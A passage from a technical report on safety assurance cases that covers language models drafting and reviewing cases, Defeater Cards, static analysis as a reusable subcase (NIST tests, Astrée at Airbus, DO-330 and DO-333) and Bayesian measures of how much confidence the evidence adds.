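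Varadarajan and colleagues present the scenario as a demonstration and report no measurements. They don't compare the tools with engineers who update a case by hand, or say how often the system would miss an important change or flag an unimportant one. They also chose a change that one of the connected tools could detect. If an operator started flying the quadcopter somewhere new, the change would be harder to detect because it might not alter any file. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defeater Cards* that frameworks of this kind need someone to specify the triggers in advance and do not support changes of context.

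### Language models as authors and reviewers

Clarissa's synthesis assistant needs formal descriptions of the system, which take time to prepare. Language models can start from ordinary documents, so several groups have tried using them to fill in templates directly.

In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) rewrote assurance case patterns as logical rules, then asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to produce cases that followed them. The models could do this, but they fell short of human experts, and Odu and colleagues recommended a semi-automatic approach. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

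Even a stronger model has to be given facts about the particular system, such as the results of last week's AFS tests. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) argues that most existing methods rely on what the model learned in training rather than on documents about the actual product. The resulting arguments have the right form but may be unsound or factually wrong.

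The framework has an AI agent search the product's files repeatedly, refining the search until local evidence supports each claim. Its intended users include small companies that must comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The design fits well with theories, because the agent would use a theory's list of evidence obligations to decide what to look for. The agent could also use the list to decide when to stop and report that the evidence doesn't exist, which seems at least as valuable.

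Other researchers have tried using models as reviewers. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that human reviewers struggle with the amount of material. A safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers may comment on the presentation without ever getting to the argument.

Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into logical rules and used them to write prompts for four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed cases from healthcare, automotive and computing. The researchers scored each review for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and classified its strengths and faults. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes made things up or wrote comments too generic to help the developers, so Yu and colleagues concluded that human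 reviewers were still needed.

Newer models have overtaken all four, so their faults matter more than their ranking. Generic comments are especially disruptive in Assurance 2.0, where an open doubt blocks a claim until someone addresses it. A model that attached "the evidence may be insufficient" to every node would stop progress on the case without identifying any specific problem.

Even so, using a language model to raise doubts is probably safer than using it to approve arguments. A human can discard a bad objection, but may never learn about a flaw that the model failed to mention. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested the idea in two case studies to establish whether it was feasible, not to measure how accurate the models were. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes such approaches as promising, but limited in coverage and dependent on human oversight.

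### Catalogues of doubts

People can also reuse doubts that others have already found, such as the defeaters listed in a theory. But a one-line defeater may be too brief for the next author to judge whether it applies to her system. Gohar and colleagues noticed that many published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work," which is too vague to be useful.

Their remedy is a standard form called a Defeater Card. They surveyed 46 papers on assurance cases and related kinds of documentation, and two of the researchers independently coded the contents. From this they derived 16 criteria for recording a doubt. The card groups its fields under six questions: what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when it arises, where in the system it applies, and how the developers will deal with it.

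One of the two worked examples is a drone that has to detect other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and the radio signals those aircraft broadcast. The original argument assumed that several sensors would be more reliable than one. The card records that, when the sensors disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. If the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can make errors worse.

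An author working on a different drone could learn from this which assumption to question and in which conditions the problem appeared. But filling in the form doesn't guarantee a good answer. The recorded mitigation limits the camera's angle to keep it from pointing near the sun. That may help with glare, but it won't fix radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause. The card does list missed aircraft as a remaining risk and marks the doubt as open.

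The other example is a molecular program, in which DNA strands carry out a computation. The argument assumed reaction speeds from idealised conditions, but the timing drifted in laboratory experiments. Gohar and colleagues have also published twelve more cards covering seven safety-critical systems. They recommend trying the cards first where one team develops a system and another maintains it, since the maintainers may have no one to ask about an old doubt. They leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

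Bloomfield and Rushby also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors record many minor doubts and leave out the serious ones to make a case look robust. A catalogue could have a similar effect even when authors are honest. An author who has answered every listed doubt may think the work is finished, and if the list has a gap, everyone who uses it may miss the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging a search for defeaters as one would judge a hazard analysis, by the quality of the method and the diligence of the people using it rather than by the number of doubts found.

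## Static analysis for coding faults as a reusable subcase

Static analysis examines a program's code for faults without running it. Bloomfield and Rushby use it as their example of a method that deserves its own theory. A test shows what happens for one set of inputs, whereas some static analysers can consider all possible inputs and show, for example, that the program never divides by zero. The reasoning from "the tool raised no alarm" to "the code has no fault of this kind" is nearly the same for every program, and so are most of the ways it can fail.

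### Tracking ranges of values

This C function averages a drone's recent altitude readings. The array has room for eight readings, each between 0 and 5,000 metres, and `n` is the number that arrived in the last second.

```
int reading[8];

int average(int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        sum = sum + reading[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return sum / n;
}
```

The function might read beyond the end of the array, let `sum` grow too large to store, or divide by zero in the last line. Engineers call faults like these run-time errors. The eight readings can take about $4 \times 10^{29}$ combinations of values, so nobody can test them all.

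An interval analysis tracks the lowest and highest values each variable could have at each point in the program. Each time it returns to the top of a loop, it merges the new ranges with the old ones.

| Rounds of the loop considered | Range of `i` | Range of `sum` |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 5,000 |
| Up to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 10,000 |
| Up to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 40,000 |
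| Up to 9 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 45,000 |

The program enters the loop only when `i` is less than `n`, and `n` is at most 8, so inside the loop `i` is at most 7. The last element of the array is `reading[7]`, so the analysis has shown that the function never reads past the end.

The range of `sum` is harder to bound. The loop actually runs at most eight times, so `sum` never exceeds 40,000. But the analysis stores a separate range for each variable, which loses the connection between `i` and `sum`. The ranges allow `i` to be 0 when `sum` is already 40,000, in which case the loop could run again and add another 5,000. The range would grow for more than 400,000 iterations before it filled a 32-bit integer, so practical analysers save time by jumping straight to the largest possible value, a shortcut called widening. The tool then raises a false alarm that `sum` may overflow.

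The false alarm comes from over-approximation. The computed ranges include every value that can occur, along with some that can't. An engineer can remove the alarm by setting the tool to unroll the loop, so that it analyses the first eight iterations separately instead of merging them. After the eighth iteration, `i` is exactly 8, so the loop ends, and `sum` is at most 40,000. This makes the analysis more precise without changing the program or adding an unproved assumption.

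The alarm about division is genuine. If no readings arrived, `n` is 0 and the function divides zero by zero. The programmer could add `if (n == 0) return 0;` before the loop, and the range of `n` at the division would then be 1 to 8.

A check like this doesn't always remove the alarm. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black and Walia, 2020), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a program that reads any integer and divides by it only after checking that it isn't zero. A tool that tracks the possible values as a single range can't exclude zero from the middle, so it raises a false alarm. The remedy is to record more about the possible values, such as their sign.

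Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the general theory behind this in the 1970s and called it abstract interpretation. It allows many ways of describing sets of values besides intervals, and gives conditions that guarantee a description includes every value that can occur. Better descriptions can reduce false alarms but can't eliminate them for every program. By Rice's theorem, any algorithm that checks a non-trivial property of program behaviour must sometimes miss a case or raise a false alarm. Researchers have also adapted abstract interpretation to neural networks, where the claims are different.

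### Sound analysers and bug-finders

If its stated assumptions hold, a sound analyser reports every possible fault of the classes it covers, so a line of code with no alarm has no such fault. Some of its alarms may be false. Many popular tools are instead heuristic bug-finders, which look for likely faults and are designed to avoid wasting the programmer's time. Flawfinder, for example, searches for suspicious patterns such as calls to functions that have caused trouble in the past. Bug-finders are useful and easy to run, but a fault may still be present when they report nothing.

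*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free static analysers and one commercial one on 27 open-source programs with 1.15 million lines of code and 192 known security vulnerabilities. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining several tools reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, but flagged about 15 percentage points more of the programs' functions for inspection.

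The same kinds of tool do much better on artificial bugs. On the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small programs with deliberate faults, an earlier study found that one of the six tools, Infer, detected 79% on average across four categories. Lipp and colleagues explain that artificial bugs are easy to spot because they usually involve a change to a single instruction. Real vulnerabilities tend to be more spread out. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) collected 815 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into 92 C and C++ projects. The changes involved 319 exploitable vulnerabilities and 1,060 vulnerable functions, or more than three functions per vulnerability. A tool that examines each function in isolation would presumably have trouble detecting many of these.

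Lipp and colleagues also found that the tools did worse on calculation errors, which include division by zero and integer overflow, than on memory-handling faults. Sound analysers can rule out calculation errors, but the study left out abstract interpretation, so it provides little evidence about sound analysers. It also used a 2018 version of Infer, so its results may understate how well current bug-finders perform.

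NIST's own comparisons support this. Its Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) gives tool makers a common set of programs to analyse. In the sixth round, results varied widely with the program and the type of bug (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023, *SATE VI Report*). The tools found simple bugs more readily than complex ones, and did worse on the convoluted C programs than on the simpler Java ones. Delaitre and colleagues still consider static analysis useful for finding security bugs, and advise developers to try tools on their own code first.

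An author therefore can't replace a sound analyser with a bug-finder in an assurance case and keep the same top claim. To conclude that few faults remain because the bug-finder found none, she would need to know how often it misses faults in code like hers, and published miss rates vary too much to give a reliable figure.

### Writing out the subcase

A template for the sound use of static analysis could have the following top claim:

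> Program $x$ has no run-time errors of the listed classes when it runs in environment $e$.

The claim should list the fault classes it covers, because tools differ in what they check. When NIST tested the analyser Frama-C in the fifth round of SATE, the tool checked for overflow only in signed integers of the standard size or larger. A claim of "no overflow" based on that analysis would have been too broad.

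As a precondition, the tool must support the language of $x$. The version of the analyser Astrée that Black and Walia tested would not have met this precondition for C++ code. The measured claim, $M$, is that the final run of tool $t$ on $x$, with settings $c$, raised only the alarms in report $r$. A substitution step leads from $M$ to the top claim if side-claims $S_1$ to $S_5$ in the table below all hold.

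Some of the side-claims concern stubs. A stub is a short stand-in for code that the analyser can't see, such as a library function.

| | Side-claim | Evidence owed | Standing defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | The tool analysed all of $x$ | A list of the files and functions it reached, compared with the real build | A build setting left code out; the analysis stopped early |
| $S_2$ | The tool's model matches the compiler and processor | A comparison of the tool's settings with the compiler and processor manuals | Integers are a different size; the compiler arranges memory differently |
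| $S_3$ | The assumptions about inputs and stubs hold | A source for each input range; a review of each stub | A sensor sends a value outside its range; a stub omits something the real function does |
| $S_4$ | Every alarm in $r$ is false | A reason for each alarm, with the reviewer's name | Somebody dismissed a real error |
| $S_5$ | The tool is fit for this use | A justification of the method's soundness, test results and qualification records | The tool has a bug; the project uses a version or settings that nobody tested |

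Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, list model fidelity and tool qualification among the conditions a side-claim should record, and add that such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. This is certainly true of static analysis, because hardly anyone will dispute $M$ once a tool has produced its report, so almost all the assessor's work is in the side-claims.

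A tool can easily skip code. Frama-C stops following a path through the program once it reaches an operation with no defined meaning, because any later results on that path would be unreliable. In 38 of the Juliet programs, the supposedly correct version of a function contained a mistake that NIST hadn't known about. Frama-C reported the mistake, stopped, and never reached the deliberate bug in the other version. When this happens, a project has to correct the error and run the tool again. Build settings can also hide code. Lipp and colleagues checked that every vulnerability was still present in the compiled programs, and dropped six that they couldn't confirm.

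The tool's model has to match the target compiler and processor because C leaves many details to them. Black and Walia note that the phrase "implementation-defined" occurs almost 200 times in the 2011 C standard. In the altitude function, `sum` can reach 40,000, which fits in a 32-bit integer. On a small processor with 16-bit integers, the limit is 32,767, so `sum` could overflow. If an engineer left the tool at its 32-bit setting, it would not report this fault.

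Assumptions about inputs are the most likely to change over a system's life. The result for `reading[i]` depends on `n` being at most 8. If a later design can receive nine readings in a second, the function will read past the end of the array, even though its code hasn't changed. The author should trace the limit to something that enforces it, such as a check in the code that receives the readings.

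Stubs can cause a tool to miss faults without any warning. AbsInt, which makes Astrée, supplied NIST with stubs for the test programs but cautioned that they were only examples and that users should always check them against their own libraries. Frama-C's library description lacked the proper conditions for `gets`, a notoriously dangerous input function, and Black and Walia left out the tests that used it. Frama-C also gave no warning of certain buffer overflows in wide-character functions until they added another library file. They noticed because they had a list of the bugs the tests were supposed to contain. An ordinary project has no such list, so somebody has to read the stubs.

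Engineers can deal with an alarm by correcting the code, making the analysis more precise, or arguing by hand that the error can't happen. After either of the first two, they rerun the tool to see whether the alarm has gone. A manual argument depends on a person's judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that if human inspection replaces static analysis, the case needs a subcase for the effectiveness of the reviewers instead of one for the soundness of the analyser. A case that uses an analyser for most of the code and people for the leftover alarms presumably needs both subcases.

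If an author can't show that an alarm is false, she can make a weaker claim, such as that $x$ has no run-time errors except possibly at twelve named places. The main case must then include an argument that those twelve are tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering how many such doubts there are (tens of minor warnings, or hundreds) and how likely and severe the faults would be.

### What the top claim leaves out

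The corrected altitude function returns 0 when no readings have arrived. It has no run-time errors, so it meets the top claim. But if the drone's failsafe monitor treats 0 as meaning that the drone is on the ground, the monitor might switch off the motors in mid-air. Meeting the top claim doesn't show that the program does the right thing, or that the requirements specified what to do when there are no readings.

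Functional correctness takes a different kind of analysis. Black and Walia describe a scale that the aerospace company Thales uses for formal verification. The lowest level, Stone, only requires programmers to keep to a restricted language. Bronze adds proof that every variable has a value before the program uses it, and the highest level, Platinum, requires proof that the software meets a complete formal specification. Airbus likewise uses abstract interpretation to look for run-time errors and separate proof tools for functional properties.

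The top claim doesn't cover timing either. The altitude function always finishes, but it might finish too late for the monitor to act. Engineers use other tools to calculate the longest time a program can take on a particular processor.

The top claim is about the source code. Extending it to the executable code takes a separate substitution step with a side-claim about the compiler. The evidence for that side-claim might be a mathematical proof that the compiler is correct or a comparison of the source and executable code. Tests on the real processor also help, and Bloomfield and Rushby often combine testing with static analysis for a single claim.

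### Astrée and the Airbus flight controls

The best-known evidence that the subcase is achievable comes from Airbus. Interest in verifying software by static analysis grew after an arithmetic overflow led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris then built Astrée, a sound analyser for C based on abstract interpretation, for programs like those that control an aircraft's flight surfaces. Engineers generate much of this code automatically from diagrams, and it repeats a cycle of reading sensors and issuing commands.

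According to AbsInt, in 2003 Astrée analysed 132,000 lines of flight-control code in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and proved that it had no run-time errors. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* identifies the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 as the first program for which the tool reached zero false alarms. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) reported proofs without false alarms after a few hours of computation. According to IEEE CSS (2019), an engineering society for control systems, analysing the software for the larger A380 took 14 hours, again with no false alarms. Cousot (2007) puts that program at a million lines. So nearly eight times as much code took about ten times as long, although the computers and the tool had probably changed.

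Airbus engineers wanted zero false alarms for safety as well as convenience. Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that users have to reduce even a small number of false alarms to none. With older tools, projects often fixed only the definite errors because there were too many possible ones to inspect, so they could never claim that the code was free of run-time errors. $S_4$ needs almost no support when no alarms are left.

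Most of these figures come from people who built, sell or use Astrée. They are better evidence of its precision than of its soundness, since a broken analyser could also produce zero alarms. A count of the run-time errors later found in code that Astrée had cleared would be more persuasive, but none of these accounts includes one.

The results also depend on the type of program. ANR, the French research agency, attributes the lack of false alarms to the tool's specialisation in software that runs as a single program in a regular cycle. It says that asynchronous software, in which several tasks can interrupt one another, is much harder to analyse, and it funded a separate project, AstréeA, to work on it. Developers of asynchronous software could use the same template, but might face far more alarms and far more work on $S_4$.

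### NIST's test for sound analysers

NIST has used its Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria to test whether analysers described as sound catch every fault. A tool passes if its developers claim that it is sound, it produces findings for at least 75% of the relevant places in the code for at least one type of fault, and every finding is correct. A finding is a definite statement that a particular place has a fault or doesn't. For a sound analyser, every place without an alarm counts as a finding that the place is safe, so a tool that misses one known bug fails.

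Frama-C passed the first version of the test, and its reports led NIST to discover unintended flaws in 416 of the test programs. In the next round, Black and Walia tested Astrée and a newer Frama-C on the Juliet programs. The bugs they considered included overflows, divisions by zero, reads and writes outside arrays, and uses of uninitialised variables. Astrée raised an alarm at all 18,954 places with known bugs considered for it, and Frama-C did so at all 18,826 considered for it.

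This contrasts strikingly with the bug-finders' results, although the Juliet programs are small and artificial. The tools' alarms also initially differed from the list of known bugs in thousands of cases. The researchers worked through these mismatches, sometimes with the tool makers' help, and found that many were errors in the list. Their individual explanations are convincing, and NIST published its scripts and data, but the test was not blind because the researchers resolved the mismatches after seeing the tools' results. Black and Walia had also planned to interpret the rules generously because they expected the tools to pass.

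They also didn't calculate whether the tools met the 75% requirement. They judged it too much work to identify every place where a fault could occur, and believed both tools would have met the requirement. It exists to exclude useless tools. An analyser that raised an alarm at every line would never miss a bug, but it wouldn't prove anything safe. NIST's test therefore supports the claim that the tools don't miss faults, but an author who needs evidence of precision has to look at results like those from Airbus.

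NIST needed three or four days of experiments, reading and advice from the tool makers to get the tools to report the errors of interest. For Frama-C, it combined the warnings from runs with four different sets of options. The evidence for $S_5$ should therefore cover the settings as well as the tool. A project that cites NIST's results but uses other options has shown only that the tool can work with NIST's options.

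### Credit under DO-330 and DO-333

In aviation, a project following DO-178C must qualify any tool it uses to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity if nobody checks the tool's output. The companion document DO-330 explains how, with five tool qualification levels from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what a faulty tool could do. A code generator could put an error into the aircraft's software, so it needs TQL-1 for Level A software. An analyser can only fail to detect an existing error, so it usually needs just TQL-5, even for Level A. The requirement rises to TQL-4 for Levels A and B if the project also uses the results to justify reducing another activity. For example, the project might remove run-time checks from the code because the analyser has shown they are unnecessary.

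At TQL-5, the project writes down what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it in the project's own environment. It doesn't have to investigate how the supplier developed the tool. Suppliers sell kits with ready-made tests and documents for this purpose, so much of the evidence for $S_5$ is already reusable. But a tool could pass all those tests and still miss a fault in a type of code the tests don't cover. Tests can't establish that a method is sound for every program, just as they can't establish that the altitude function is safe for every set of readings.

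DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, deals with this more directly. It allows a project to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, including abstract interpretation. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the project must justify that the method is sound and state and justify every assumption of the analysis. NIST took its definition of soundness from this supplement, which says a sound analysis "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true".

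These conditions closely match $S_2$, $S_3$ and the part of $S_5$ about the method, so a project that has met them could reuse most of the work in an assurance case. However, an analysis of run-time errors earns only partial credit for the DO-178C objective that source code should be accurate and consistent, which also covers matters such as timing and memory use. DO-333 also still requires some testing on the target hardware, because the analysis relies on a model of the hardware that could be wrong.

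### Language models and dismissed alarms

Inspecting alarms by hand is slow, and in 2025 and 2026 several research groups studied using language models to sort real alarms from false ones. Much of this work concerns tools that find security bugs, which may give a team thousands of alarms to prioritize. If a model only reorders the alarms for people to read, its mistakes waste time but don't affect the claim. But $S_4$ depends on every dismissal being correct if the model dismisses alarms that nobody then reads.

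Suppose a sound analyser raises 500 alarms and ten of them are real errors. A model that dismissed all 500 would be right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. The important measure is how often a model dismisses a real error. Even if a model recognised each real error with 99% probability, and its mistakes were independent, it would have nearly a 10% chance of dismissing at least one of the ten.

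The top claim is that the program has no errors of the listed classes, so one wrongly dismissed alarm is enough to make it false. It can also invalidate results elsewhere in the program because, as Souyris and Delmas point out, the behaviour of a C program is undefined after a run-time error. Suppose the analyser has shown that `reading[i]` is safe on the basis that `n` is at most 8. If someone dismisses a genuine alarm about writing past the end of an array, and the stray write changes `n` to 100, that result no longer holds, even though the tool made no mistake and raised no alarm there.

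In Assurance 2.0, an author could record each alarm as a defeater. An opinion that the alarm is probably false, whether from a model or a hurried engineer, wouldn't refute the defeater, so the top claim would remain unsupported. A well-designed study might show that a model is more reliable than the engineers it replaces, but the study would have to use alarms from sound analysers on similar code and include enough real errors to measure how many the model dismissed.

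It is safer to have the model suggest how to make the analysis more precise, for instance by unrolling a particular loop. The engineer applies the suggestion and runs the analyser again, and if the suggestion was poor, the alarm remains. This protection is lost if the model supplies an assumption that the tool doesn't check, such as "`n` is never more than 8", because a false assumption can suppress a real alarm. Changes to the code also need review by someone who knows the drone. The model might propose `if (n == 0) return 0;`, which would remove the division alarm, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether 0 is a safe altitude to report.

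## How much confidence a reused subcase adds

An assessor who accepts a static analysis subcase still has to decide how much confidence it should add. She may be very confident that a program has no run-time errors even if the analysis gave her little reason to think so.

Bloomfield and Rushby model a test campaign in their 2025 report, using invented numbers. In their model, most of the confidence in the system exists before testing. The system starts with about a 98.5% chance of being correct, because its specification is probably right and its developers are good. Passing the tests raises that chance to 99.5%, but an incorrect system would also pass them 33% of the time.

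The weak point is the test oracle, which often fails to detect wrong results. Bloomfield and Rushby then add a check, before testing begins, that the specification is clear enough to test against. With this check, an incorrect system passes only 13% of the time, a large improvement in the evidence. But confidence after a pass rises only from 99.5% to just under 99.9%, so someone who looked only at the final figure could easily miss the improvement.

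### Measuring the evidence

Let $C$ be a claim and $E$ the evidence for it. $P(C)$ is the assessor's confidence in the claim before she sees the evidence, and $P(C \mid E)$ is her confidence afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several confirmation measures of how strongly $E$ supports $C$, including one that Keynes proposed in 1921:

$$\text{Keynes}(C,E) = \log \frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)}.$$

Another comes from Good, who worked on it with Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War:

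$$\text{Good}(C,E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

Here $\neg C$ means that the claim is false. Keynes' measure compares confidence in the claim before and after the evidence. Good's measure compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. For both, a positive value means the evidence supports the claim, and zero means the evidence is irrelevant.

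For illustration, suppose the claim is that a program has no run-time errors of the listed classes, and the assessor starts at 0.5. The evidence is a clean report, with no alarms. A program without errors gets a clean report with probability 0.9, since the tool sometimes raises false alarms. If the program does have an error, a sound analyser gives a clean report with probability 0.01. This would be zero if all the side-claims held, so the 1% allows for mistakes such as a bad stub. A heuristic bug-finder misses the error half the time. For the sound analyser, Bayes' theorem gives

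$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} \approx 0.99.$$

| | Sound analyser | Heuristic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean report if there are no errors | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a clean report if there is an error | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Confidence after a clean report | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Keynes' measure (base-10 logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Good's measure (base-10 logarithm) | 1.95 | 0.26 |

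The two clean reports might look identical, and they differ in value only because of the figure in the second row. A theory of static analysis can justify only part of that figure. It can show that the method misses nothing under its assumptions, but the project has to show that the assumptions hold. If nobody had reviewed the stubs, the assessor might raise the 0.01 to 0.1. Her confidence after a clean report would then be 0.9, and Good's measure would fall to 0.95.

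When confidence starts at 0.5, Keynes' measure can't exceed 0.30 even if the evidence proves the claim, because confidence can at most double. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an expert goes from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), and Keynes' measure is 0.26. They call this "rather lukewarm", although it is most of the way to the maximum. They then suggest trying Good's measure, which separates 0.9 from 0.99 much more clearly.

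Good's measure also doesn't depend on the assessor's initial confidence. If she knew the programmers were careful and started with a confidence of 0.95, a clean report from the heuristic tool would raise it to 0.97. Keynes' measure would drop to 0.01, but Good's would still be 0.26. Good's measure is therefore more natural for a reused subcase, since assessors on different projects will start with different opinions of the code.

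Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and reports that it is an ace. The chance that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, and Good's measure is 1.2, but the card is still probably another ace. The chance that it is red hasn't changed, even though the ace of hearts is red.

If a tool reports that a program has no division by zero, it becomes more likely that the program has "no division by zero and no overflow", even if the tool never checked for overflow. The measure would be positive even though the subcase had no evidence about overflow. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from examples like this that each part of a combined claim needs its own support.

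Assessors don't have to produce exact probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a verbal scale on which "very confident" stands for 0.99, "neutral" for 0.5 and "very surprised" for 0.01. They also suggest asking for the same judgement in two ways. Keynes' measure is equal to $\log P(E \mid C)/P(E)$, so an expert can estimate those probabilities as well, and should reconsider if the two answers disagree. In many cases they would accept an informal judgement of how surprising the evidence would be if the claim were false, which is the question behind Good's measure.

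### Static analysis after successful tests

Suppose a program has passed its tests ($E_1$), and the developers can afford either more tests or a static analysis. Call the new evidence $E_2$. The rules of probability give

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}.$$

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises confidence. It is large when the new result is likely if the claim is true, but would otherwise be surprising even after the successful tests.

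More tests of the same kind usually add little confidence, because their results are predictable. Suppose the first tests have raised confidence that a program is correct to 0.8. A correct program will certainly pass the next batch, but a faulty program that passed the first batch will probably pass this one too, say with probability 0.95. The probability of a pass is therefore $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.99$, so a pass raises confidence by a factor of $1/0.99$, to about 0.81.

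For the sound analyser, the chance of a clean report is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.722$. Confidence rises by a factor of $0.9/0.722$, to more than 0.99. The analyser is useful because it covers inputs that the tests did not.

This assumes that the faults the tests missed are no harder for the analyser to find, but they might be. In the altitude function, `n` was supposed to be at most 8. If the testers and the person who set up the analyser both took that limit from the same document, and the document was wrong, neither method would cover nine readings. If the analyser had a 50% chance of missing the faults that survive testing, a clean report would raise confidence only from 0.8 to 0.88. An assessor should therefore check which assumptions the two methods share before giving credit for both.

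In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe how methods combine in terms of concerns, the possible ways a claim could be false. Their example is a claim that software has no unreachable code. Testing hasn't quite reached the required coverage, so the developers add static analysis. Testing alone eliminates some concerns, static analysis alone eliminates others, and both methods eliminate many. Confidence in the claim is the share of concerns, weighted by probability, that at least one method has eliminated.

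Suppose testing alone gives 95% confidence and static analysis alone gives 90%. If the methods are independent, static analysis should eliminate 90% of the doubt left after testing. The remaining doubt is the product of the two doubts, $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$, so confidence is 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby require both subclaims to be true before the argument counts as sound, and they calculate confidence only after that. An author therefore can't fall back on one method if the other fails.

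The argument also needs a side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the side-claim, so if that is 90%, overall confidence falls to about 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone gave 95%, and confidence would stay there even if static analysis eliminated nothing new. A fairer estimate would be 99.5% if the side-claim holds and 95% if it doesn't, for a weighted average of about 99%. Multiplying makes more sense when the side-claim's failure would leave the parent claim with no support.

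The independence assumption matters more when the individual figures are low. With two methods at 49% each, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% (complete overlap) to 98% (no overlap). Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer specialists to write a theory for a particular combination of methods rather than have each project guess. For instance, MC/DC testing is known to detect certain kinds of fault, so a theory could pair it with a static analysis that detects others.

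### Adding up doubts

Often the subclaims cover different things, all of which have to be true. A case might need five components to work, with 99% confidence in each. The parent claim can be false only if at least one subclaim is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

$$\text{doubt}(\text{parent}) \le \text{doubt}_1 + \text{doubt}_2 + \dots + \text{doubt}_n.$$

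Five doubts of 0.01 therefore leave doubt of up to 0.05, and doubt about any side-claim adds a further term. This sum-of-doubts rule doesn't assume that the subclaims are independent. If they were, multiplying the confidences would give $0.99^5$, or about 0.951, which is almost the same as the 0.95 from adding the doubts.

Subclaims that look separate may not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby mention software tasks that must not take each other's processor time or overwrite each other's memory. The same operating-system kernel may enforce both properties, so one bug in it could break both.

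The rule becomes useless in a large case. If every step has three subclaims and a side-claim, an argument four levels deep rests on 256 items of evidence. Even with 99% confidence in each item, multiplying the confidences gives less than 10% confidence in the top claim, and summing the doubts gives zero. Deleting a whole branch of evidence would also raise the calculated confidence, which makes the figure absurd as a guide for authors.

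Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a formula for each step according to how its subclaims relate, and no longer recommend either calculation for general use. The table shows the results of five of their formulas for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims relate | Formula | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and any dependence is possible | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
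| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of confidences | 0.61 |
| Each covers its own equal share of the concerns | Average | 0.85 |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | Largest confidence | 0.90 |
| Each independently addresses the same concerns | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

The choice of formula matters far more than whether one of the inputs is 0.8 or 0.85. An author under pressure could also choose too generous a formula, so the assessor should ask for the reason behind the choice before she looks at the result.

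Reusing a theory makes the doubts about different components dependent, because the theory is either right or wrong for all of them. If a case applies the same theory to five components, with a 1% doubt about the theory and a 1% doubt about each application, the total doubt is at most 6%, because the doubt about the theory counts only once. Adding both doubts for every component would give 10%.

### When twenty systems share one theory

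The same dependence seems less desirable across different systems. If 20 systems rely on one theory that has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 1% chance that all 20 cases lose that support together; otherwise, none does.

Suppose instead that 20 teams each write their own argument, that each argument also has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the mistakes are independent. The expected number of flawed cases is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one case is flawed rises to 18%, and the chance that all of them are flawed is practically zero.

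If the theory were wrong, everyone would lose a reason to believe that the 20 systems are safe, all at the same time. The systems wouldn't all fail, since the programs might be free of run-time errors anyway, and the error in the theory might concern an unusual feature of the language that only two of them use. Losing that reason might be tolerable for 20 models of toaster. It would be much worse for the flight controls of most of the world's airliners, because grounding all those aircraft would be a different kind of disaster.

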